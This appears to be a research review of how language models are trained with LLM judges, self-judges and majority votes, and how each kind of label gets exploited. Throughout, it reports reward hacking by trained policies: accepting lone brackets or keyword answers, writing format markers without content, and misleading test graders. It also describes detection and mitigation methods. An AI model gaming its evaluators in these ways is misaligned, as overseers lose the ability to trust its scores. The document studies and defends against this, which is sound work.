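| *Grad2Reward*, Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 |
| *Grad2Reward*, Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 |
| *Grad2Reward*, Qwen3-30B as judge | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 |

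The self-judge produced 90–97% of the gain from the 30B judge. Replacing it with the 30B judge added 0.7 points on average, while crediting individual tokens added almost three points over ordinary GRPO. The study did not compare judges under ordinary GRPO, so it is unclear whether the choice of judge would matter more without token-level credit.

As in Ye and colleagues' experiment, the self-judge used external rubrics supplied with the datasets. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, and the ResearchQA rubrics came from survey articles. Rubric quality can matter more than the choice of judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench after training with reference-based rubrics and 32.0 after training with rubrics written without reference answers. That 3.9-point difference is almost three times the effect of changing the judge in *Grad2Reward*.

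The test grader was closely related to the largest training judge, and may have been the same model. Any bias they shared should have favoured the policy trained by that judge, so it can't explain why the self-judged policy scored so close to it. Shared bias may still have inflated the gains for every policy, since three of the four judges were Qwen models. With Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the grader, the self-judged policy's gain on HealthBench was 8.3 points instead of 12.3. Zhang and colleagues did not use this second grader to compare the judges.

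One of the paper's examples raises doubts about how well the scores reflect medical quality. The paper presents a trained policy's advice on malaria drugs as accurate, but the advice contradicts itself. It first states that chloroquine does not work against one of the two main malaria parasites, then describes the drug as effective against most strains. A rubric that rewards mentioning parasites, drugs and side effects could still give this answer a high score.

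### A judge as a supplement to automatic checks

Some tasks combine an open-ended request with a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit. If the program supplies the whole reward, a policy can learn to meet the constraint and neglect the request. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for definitions of four musical terms, with a special marker in place of bullet points. The trained policy wrote the markers and the terms but no definitions. Across five model settings, this kind of training lowered average answer quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

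In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues tested whether a judge could prevent this. The policy's reward was the share of constraints it met, plus a bonus of 0.1 if it met at least one and the judge scored the answer above that judge's own average. Using each judge's own average meant that a judge that scored everything higher did not give more bonuses as a result. One run used the untrained policy as the judge and another used Qwen3-30B-A3B.

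| Measure | Tülu 3 8B, self-judge | Tülu 3 8B, 30B judge | Qwen3-4B, self-judge | Qwen3-4B, 30B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench: constraints met | 28.1 | 26.9 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| IFBench: answer quality (1–10) | 4.64 | 5.43 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| AdvancedIF: all criteria met | 30.2 | 28.9 | 44.2 | 46.9 |
| AdvancedIF: share of criteria met | 71.4 | 70.5 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| FollowBench: all constraints met | 60.3 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 66.1 |
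| FollowBench: share of constraints met | 69.0 | 74.3 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench: consecutive levels passed | 2.86 | 3.01 | 3.26 | 3.29 |
| ComplexBench: word use | 60.5 | 60.6 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| ComplexBench: meaning | 62.1 | 60.5 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| ComplexBench: usefulness | 57.7 | 55.7 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| ComplexBench: format | 51.1 | 51.1 | 55.3 | 56.0 |

The 30B judge's policies scored higher on 14 of the 22 results, though four of those leads were smaller than 0.1. The clearest difference was in Tülu's answer quality, where the 30B judge led by 0.79 points, compared with only 0.09 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B may be a better judge than the older Tülu model, but the study does not report the accuracy of either. The study repeated each test three times but trained only one policy per setting, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

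The small bonus sometimes has a large effect because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If all eight samples meet every constraint and four get the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0 and the advantages are +1 and −1, so the judge determines the entire update. If four samples meet every constraint, four meet none, and two of the successful ones get the bonus, the advantages are about +1.09, +0.90 and −1.00, and the program determines most of the update. The experiment therefore tests the judges mainly on groups where the program gives all the answers the same score.

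GPT-5.6 Sol graded answer quality with the same prompt that the training judges had used. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped the judge-trained policies on that measure. The other benchmarks are a better test. On one of them, FollowBench, Tülu met all constraints on 65.3% of questions before training, and on fewer after training with either judge.

The study's own method, CALIF, is a different self-label that often beat both judges. It uses a frozen copy of the policy to calculate how probable an answer is when the constraints are left out of the prompt. The answer gets a bonus if its average log-probability falls between those of two answers the copy wrote, one with the constraints and one without. Above the upper limit, the whole reward is zero, which discourages repetitive text. The limit matters because rewarding probability directly more than tripled the length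 of Qwen3-1.7B's answers and lowered their quality from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF outscored both judge-trained policies on 10 of 11 measures with Tülu and 7 of 11 with Qwen3-4B.

### Self-judging and agreement among samples

Agreement among samples can also supply labels for open-ended answers. Ong, Ryan and colleagues compared this method with self-judging in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-9B on four tasks: explaining why someone in a video did something (IntentQA), identifying a speaker's sentiment (MOSEI), detecting humour (UR-FUNNY), and following a preference from earlier in a conversation (PrefEval).

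For sentiment and humour, agreement was measured by majority vote over fixed labels. For the other tasks, a frozen copy of the policy received the question and the sampled answers and chose the answer most consistent with the majority. The self-judge was also a frozen copy, but it received the video or conversation and judged each answer separately. The scores are averages over three training runs.

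| Reward | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 44.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 56.8 | 66.8 | 59.9 | 41.4 |
| Self-judge, direct verdict | 57.3 | 67.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
| Self-judge, evidence tests | 58.5 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 75.4 |

Direct self-judging scored only about half a point higher than agreement on the first three tasks. It scored 5.4 points higher on PrefEval, but the standard deviations between runs there were 5.2 and 6.2. This is weak evidence that direct self-judging is better. On UR-FUNNY, both methods made the policy worse.

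The PrefEval average combines two opposite results. Agreement scored higher than the self-judge when users stated their preference outright (62.3 vs. 57.0), but lower when the preference was only implied by the user's persona (27.9 vs. 43.2). This is probably because most samples miss an implied preference, so agreement rewards answers that ignore it. The selector couldn't correct this because it never saw the conversation. It was also at a disadvantage because only samples worded exactly like the chosen answer earned the reward, so other answers with the same meaning counted as wrong.

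Ong and colleagues also applied *TTRL* directly to the test questions. The PrefEval score fell from 44.7 to 36.5 when the vote used four samples per question, and to 18.3 when it used sixteen.

The way the self-judge worked mattered much more than the choice between direct verdicts and agreement. In the study's own method, the frozen copy compares two answers and writes claims about the input that would support one over the other. If the answers interpret "Nice job" as praise and sarcasm, a claim might be that the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The copy then checks each claim against the input without seeing the answers. An answer's score is

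share of supporting claims that hold − share of opposing claims that hold

If three of the four claims supporting an answer hold and one of the four opposing it does, the answer's score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Samples that give the highest-scoring answer receive the reward.

On PrefEval, this raised the score to 75.4, close to the untrained Qwen3.5-27B's 76.6. No run used the 27B model as a judge, so the study doesn't show whether a larger judge would have done as well with simple verdicts. In single training runs, the PrefEval score reached 77.8 with new claims written for the policy's latest answers, but only 46.6 with fixed claims.

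The tests in this study are less vulnerable to shared tastes than the others, because MOSEI and UR-FUNNY have human labels and GPT-5-nano graded the other two tasks with access to a human answer or the user's actual preference. However, Ong and colleagues used labelled validation questions to choose the best checkpoint from each run, which may have hidden later declines.

### When the stronger judge clearly wins

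The choice of external judge made a larger difference in a study by Scale AI. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, keeping everything else the same. Before training, they measured how often several candidate judges agreed with the majority of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

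| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Criteria wrongly accepted, medicine | Agreement, science | Criteria wrongly accepted, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The wrongly accepted criteria are a share of all criteria, so these figures are lower than false-positive rates.

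On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving and reached 0.316. The panel's scores showed the same pattern in both subjects. Each setting had one training run, but the results agree across the two subjects and an outside benchmark.

Even the stronger judge's success depended on whether the panel graded with rubrics. With the medical rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Quality still fell less with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, than with GPT-4o-mini when the panel graded without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, the drops in overall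 quality were 0.95 and 2.26 points in medicine, and 0.31 and 1.65 in science.

A more capable judge does not always make such a difference. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained three copies of the same policy with the same rubrics, each with a different judge: a 32B model, Qwen3-235B or a Claude Sonnet model. All three policies improved by similar amounts, even though the test grader, Sonnet 4.6, was related to the Sonnet judge. The Sonnet judge also rewarded longer answers, so the policy trained with it reached the length limit more often. All three judges may have applied the rubrics well enough that greater general ability added little.

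### Why self-judges often come close

The simplest explanation is that some of the "stronger" judges were not much more accurate. Both *Grad2Reward* and Yoon and colleagues used a Qwen3-30B model as the largest judge, and neither reports its accuracy. In the table above, Qwen3-30B-A3B was by far the worst candidate. Mahmoud and colleagues had each judge mark all the criteria in one call, though, and the model may do better with a separate call for each criterion, as in *Grad2Reward*. Still, a judge's size is a poor substitute for measuring its accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that training with a 4B judge that reasoned before scoring produced a policy with much higher test scores than training with a 14B judge that scored without reasoning, though the higher scores came partly from misleading the grader.

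An easy rubric can also reduce the difference between judges. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something in the answer, and only 8.6% to criteria for avoiding errors or other faults. A small model can often check whether an answer mentions a topic. Judges differ more on harder criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that the accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 55.7% to 84.8% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where guessing would score 50%. But the gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B was still large on the rubrics that were mostly about content, so an easy rubric can reduce the difference only if the weaker judge can apply the criteria reliably.

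A small policy may be unable to benefit from better labels, so the 1.5B policy in *Grad2Reward* might reach the same limit with any reasonable judge. But a policy of that size should also be a poor judge of its own outputs, which makes its success harder to explain by size alone. The larger policies in the study by Yoon and colleagues had mixed results and don't settle the question.

A weak test grader makes all differences look smaller. If it accepts a share h of the criteria that an answer meets and a share f of those it does not, then

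measured difference = (h − f) × true difference

Suppose answers meet 35% of the criteria and the grader makes errors at Qwen3-30B-A3B's rates in medicine. Then h is about 0.97 and f about 0.57, so a true difference of 3 points appears as 1.2. With GPT-OSS-120B's error rates, it would appear as 2.5. A lenient grader could therefore hide a real advantage for the larger judge in *Grad2Reward*. However, it would shrink the total gains in the same proportion, so the self-judge would still have about 90% of the larger judge's gain on HealthBench. Leniency can explain small differences in points, but not the self-judge's large share of the gain, unless the grader's errors also differ between the policies.

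Training length may also matter. GPT-4o-mini's policy improved for 200 steps before declining, so an experiment that stopped there would have missed the decline. A useful next test would add a frozen copy of the policy to the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, measure the copy's accuracy before training, and train for the same 450 steps.

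## How training exploits the errors of each kind of label

A judge's accuracy before training can overstate its accuracy during training, because training rewards the policy for answers the judge wrongly accepts. A mistake that seems too rare to matter at first can become common, such as accepting any answer that contains the word "python", as the judge did in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

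A judge that is more accurate at the start can be worse in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen policy to occasionally write a few meaningless answers, then trained it on maths problems. One of their judges was a version of another that its developers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original, but it accepted a lone bracket as the correct answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

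### The gap between judged and true accuracy

Zhou measures exploitation as the share of answers a judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let A be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Subtracting A from the acceptance formula given earlier leaves

gap = (1 − A) × FPR − A × FNR

When 20% of the answers are correct and the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.91 and a false-negative rate of 0.04, it accepts 92% of all answers. Its acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.728 − 0.008 = 0.72.

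The gap can't exceed 1 − A, the share of answers that are wrong. If the policy were right 90% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the gap would be only 0.10 × 0.91 − 0.90 × 0.04 ≈ 0.06. The gap can therefore be small because the policy is accurate, even if the judge is poor.

The formula also shows that a high false-positive rate weakens the incentive to be correct. If the judge accepts 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, raising the policy's accuracy by ten points raises the acceptance rate by about three points. Once the judge accepts 91% of wrong answers, the same improvement raises the acceptance rate by only half a point.

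### Self-judging

In Zhou's main experiment, published in July 2026, Qwen3-4B trained on its own GSM8K verdicts for two rounds of DPO, without written reasoning. The share of test answers that the model accepted rose from 0.72 to an average of 0.94 over three runs, while its accuracy stayed near 0.20, so the gap between the two grew from 0.51 to 0.74.

Most of this came from changes in the answers. When Zhou used the untrained model as a frozen judge on 128 test questions, the judge's false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter after training, so length bias doesn't explain the rise. Running DPO on the same data with gold labels left the gap almost unchanged and raised accuracy by 0.03, so DPO alone doesn't explain the rise either.

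Judges from other families also accepted more of the trained policy's mistakes. The table shows the run with the smallest effect.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Correct answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
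| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

Zhou calls this a blind spot shared by all judges that lack a reference answer. The Gemma results support that more clearly than the Llama results. Llama's acceptance rate rose nine points for wrong answers and fell ten points for correct ones, so it became worse at telling them apart without becoming much more lenient. Acceptance of wrong answers also rose most when the judge was the policy's own model, which suggests that some of what the policy learned was specific to that judge.

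Requiring several judges to agree did not stop the exploitation. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judge families accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. A Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward also accepted more wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%.

With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, training exploited the judge's errors in only three of five runs. In those three, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no improvement in accuracy. In the other two, neither the acceptance rate nor the false-positive rate rose.

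The gap was small for policies that were already accurate. When Qwen3-4B could reason in writing, it solved 84% of problems in a variant of GSM8K, and the gap after training was 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it was 89% accurate and the gap was −0.04, so the judge slightly underestimated it. But the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers to the maths problems after training, so training on its labels would do little to correct the remaining errors.

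### Committing to an answer first

Zhou first prompted the judge to work out the answer itself and reject anything uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The next prompt required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only a match. This cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Zhou concludes that the judge could solve the problems but tended to accept whatever answer it saw.

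If the judge really reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate is then at most

1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%. The rate of 71.9% is far above that, which is evidence that the judge's supposedly independent calculation depended on the answer it was shown.

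Zhou also used the method as a training reward, with the judge solving each problem before it saw the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the test sample. The new reward prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat over two rounds.

The experiment also gave the judge an unusual advantage. The policy and the judge were the same model, but only the policy had to answer without written reasoning, so the judge solved 93% of the problems and the policy about 20%. In ordinary self-judging, both could write out their reasoning, so the judge would often make the same mistake as the policy, and its verdict would be little better than a vote with one extra sample.

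Krumdick and colleagues found that having judges write their own reference answers usually made grading worse on questions the judges couldn't answer. Zhou found a similar limit on programming problems, where a judge picked the best of 16 programs and hidden tests checked its choice. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced an 8B judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23, but raised a 1.7B judge's gap from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of the smaller model's solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match, so it doesn't yet work for essays or advice.

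### Frozen external judges

Wang's October 2026 study, which included two judges discussed earlier, used GRPO to train 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 policies. The judges were frozen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that gave verdicts without reasoning. The study tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs each. The table shows the seven judges used to train the 0.5B policy, which had an accuracy of 0.33 before training.

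| Judge | AUC before training | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
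| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Judges with a lower AUC usually ended up accepting more wrong answers. Because the judges started with different false-positive rates, Wang compared them by the share of the possible increase in that rate that had occurred. Over the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between this share and AUC was −0.69. The 95% interval was wide (−0.94 to −0.14), and it understates the uncertainty because the combinations share policies and judges.

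No combination raised the average accuracy of the policy's most likely answers by more than 4 percentage points at any stage of training, and with weak judges that accuracy fell sharply. The accuracy of random samples often rose early on. After 50 steps with the 3B Qwen judge, the 1.5B policy's random samples were 23 points more accurate, but its most likely answers had improved by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Training had mainly made the policy give its most likely answers more often, as majority-vote rewards do.

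Wang repeated the training with gold labels to test whether the judges' labels were the problem. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so they were the problem for that policy. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its small size and the short run may partly explain why it didn't improve with judges, but they wouldn't explain why weak judges made it worse.

Agnihotri and Kapoor did improve a policy with external judges, but those judges had 27 billion parameters. Wang's study is better evidence about small judges that give one-word verdicts than about external judges in general.

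### Judge quality or the capability gap

Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test whether a judge resists exploitation for longer when it has a larger capability advantage over the policy, as some researchers expect. Both contradicted this prediction. In one, a 3B judge trained the 0.5B policy and a 7B judge trained the 1.5B policy. The 3B judge had the larger advantage, but it accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge.

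These comparisons favour the judge's own quality as the explanation, but the 12 combinations together can't separate it from the capability gap between judge and policy. A better judge also has a larger advantage over the same policy, so the two usually rise together. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well as the policy did, so the important case of a clearly weaker judge remains untested.

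In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied a judge weaker than the model being trained and found that weakening the judge further made exploitation faster. Weakening the judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap between it and the model, so either could explain the result.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Letting a judge reason may not solve the problem. In experiments from March 2026, Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of judge over up to 1,200 training steps. GPT-OSS-120B was both the model that the judges imitated and the test grader. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

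| Judge | Agreement with the test grader before policy training | Policies' final scores from the test grader |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning trained with rewards only | 85.1 | low |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the test grader | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the test grader | 89.3 | high |

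Agreement before training poorly predicted final scores. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but still led to low final scores, while the 4B judge with copied reasoning led to high ones. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

As described earlier, the high scores came partly from misleading the grader. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama-3.1-8B policy and consistently found this deception. Adding specific warnings to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt did not make it detect the deception.

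The two 4B reasoning judges may help explain this. They agreed with the test grader about equally well, but only the one that had copied the grader's reasoning produced policies with high scores. That judge may have picked up the grader's weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to fool the judge could also fool the grader. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Predicting exploitation before training

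A flaw can spread only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a measure called exposure:

exposure = samples per step × how often the policy writes the flaw × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose the policy generates 256 samples per step. One kind of bad answer makes up 2% of samples and the judge accepts 60% of these, so about 3.1 earn a reward per step. Another kind makes up 1% of samples and the judge accepts 90%, so about 2.3 earn a reward. The first kind should dominate the policy's outputs sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second.

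In all 12 of the main training runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone identified the right flaw in only six of these runs. Lyu and colleagues recorded the exposure scores before training, so this is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards. But the policies had learned the flaws from fine-tuning data, and policies without that fine-tuning did not exploit any flaws within 300 training steps. Exposure also covers only flaws that developers already know to look for.

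All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. If a meaningless answer is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, its GRPO advantage is about +2.65. If the judge also accepts five correct answers, that advantage falls to about +0.58. Mistaken rewards therefore have the most influence on hard problems, which are also where better labels would help the policy most.

Zhou proposed a simpler score, which multiplies the judge's initial false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong. For Qwen3-4B, it was 0.65 × 0.79 ≈ 0.51. Higher scores generally went with larger gaps. Wang compared several more complicated predictors and tested the most promising one on three new judges, where it did no better than the judge's AUC.

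### Warning signs during training

For rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation using the criteria that the training judge marked as newly met since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three models on the expert panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects.

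GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B made three similar kinds of errors as judges. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that the answer never made, or gave credit for a related topic instead of the required point. Each kind made up roughly a third of the errors. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

The exploitation rate requires a stronger panel at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how probable those answers were with and without the rubric:

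self-internalisation gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

If the averages are −0.50 and −0.30 per token, the gap is −0.20. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four training runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the best panel score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so with GPT-4o-mini it didn't show when to stop.

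The policy's probabilities are unreliable as rewards but promising as a monitor. They work as a monitor partly because training doesn't reward the policy for improving them. The evidence comes from one run per setting. The panel that set the target also used the rubric, so the measure may miss faults that the rubric omits.

### Dropping rubric criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) is designed to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. A habit that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only when that criterion is kept. The method scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

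They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the test grader, with complete rubrics for every test.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

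Criterion dropout had little effect on the best scores but reduced the later decline. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, so exploitation continued but was less severe. Results for smaller models were mixed, and each setting had one training run.

Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward nearly the same thing. If two criteria both ask for a clear structure and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, that reward disappears only 25% of the time, compared with 50% if they are dropped together. Dropping similar criteria together improved scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0, perhaps because it encouraged the policy to exploit those criteria.

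Dropout can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, training in Mahmoud and colleagues' study produced a policy that the panel preferred when it used the rubric and disliked when it didn't. Yang and colleagues used rubrics in all their tests, so it's unclear whether dropout would reduce this problem.

### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model. A policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a solution to a competition-style maths problem, then the same model, acting as a critic, argued that it was wrong. A weaker frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and gave eight verdicts. If six favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updated the model in both roles, so the method combines an external judge with the policy's criticism of its own work.

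Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at recognising correct solutions, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and accuracy near its peak. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with gold labels, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap to gold labels. The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points, since developers without gold labels can't tell when to stop training.

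Debate worked only with limits on the critic. In early experiments, critics wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words or less prevented this but leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. Critics still learned to raise trivial objections, and they rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even when prompted to. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster exploitation, and using a critic that did not train with the solver worked no better than having none.

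Earlier results on debate are less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar training study in which critics learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested judging without training and found that debate helped in three of five pairings of models and tasks. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

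### Exploiting a judge and exploiting a vote

Majority-vote training can produce an even larger gap than a judge can. Once every sample gives the same wrong answer, the vote accepts all of them and the gap is 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports nearly this outcome for Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025, where the share of samples giving the most common answer approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

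A policy trained against a frozen judge can exploit only the errors that judge makes. Wang's 7B Qwen judge still rejected about half of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers after more than 100 steps. A vote has no such limit, because any wrong answer counts as correct once enough samples agree on it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, so votes, like judges, are less reliable on hard problems.

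Collapse under voting is easier to detect than exploitation of a judge. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the different final answers in each training batch, which requires no gold labels, and saw the number drop rapidly as accuracy fell. Exploiting a judge may not reduce that number. In one of Wang's examples, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. A batch full of such mistakes would still contain a normal variety of answers.

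The two problems also need different remedies. Ye, Zhang and colleagues kept training from directly updating the final answer's tokens, so the policy couldn't increase its reward just by making one number more likely. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to each answer's share of the votes. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method averaged 43.3% across nine tests, compared with 41.4% for the best majority-vote checkpoint and 43.9% for gold labels. Leaving out the answer tokens would probably help much less with a judge, which also reads the solution, because the policy could still learn to make a wrong solution more convincing.

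## What each kind of label costs

Stronger judges tend to be harder to exploit, but developers pay for every verdict. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a study of preference training, sets out the terms in the cost of using a judge in tests. The same sum works for training:

judging cost = prompts × calls per prompt × retry factor × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The retry factor is 1 if every call works and 1.05 if developers repeat one call in twenty. Developers who run the judge on their own or rented chips pay by the hour instead of by the token. They also pay for the time the chips running the policy sit idle until verdicts arrive, for the labels used to train or calibrate the judge, and for runs lost to collapse or reward hacking.

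### Calls in one training step

Consider one GRPO step with 256 prompts and eight samples for each, or 2,048 answers in all.

| Source of the label | Calls to a judge |
|---|---|
| Pointwise score | 256 × 8 = 2,048 |
| One sample compared with the other seven, both orders | 256 × 14 = 3,584 |
| All pairs, one order | 256 × 28 = 7,168 |
| All pairs, both orders | 256 × 56 = 14,336 |
| Seven-item rubric, one criterion per call | 2,048 × 7 = 14,336 |
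| Majority vote | 0 |
| Certainty reward | 0 |

Judging takes the same number of calls with an external judge as with a self-judge. Marking all seven criteria in one call would bring the rubric back down to 2,048 calls, but doing this made the small judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* more lenient.

### The same step at current prices

Suppose a question takes 200 tokens, an answer 600, the grading instructions (including any criterion) 200, and the judge's output 300. A pointwise or rubric call then has 1,000 input tokens, and a pairwise call has 1,600.

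The table uses prices from November 2026. The rates for the large model, GPT-6.2 Astra, come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and OpenAI also lists the small model, GPT-6 Luna. The other two come from *Models & Pricing* by Thinking Machines, which rents out computing for training open models.

| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Pointwise | All pairs, one order | Seven-item rubric |
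|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 / $40.00 | $40.96 | $177.77 | $286.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.33 / $0.84 | $1.19 | $5.59 | $8.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, as its own judge | $0.195 / $0.60 | $0.77 | $3.53 | $5.38 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.51 | $2.22 | $3.58 |

At Thinking Machines' rates, having Qwen3-8B write the 2,048 answers for one step and then training it on them costs about $1.54. Judging the answers pointwise costs 27 times as much with GPT-6.2 Astra and a third as much with GPT-6 Luna. Over 300 steps, generation and training cost about $460, Luna's pointwise verdicts $154 and Astra's $12,288. Using the seven-item rubric would raise Astra's total to about $86,000.

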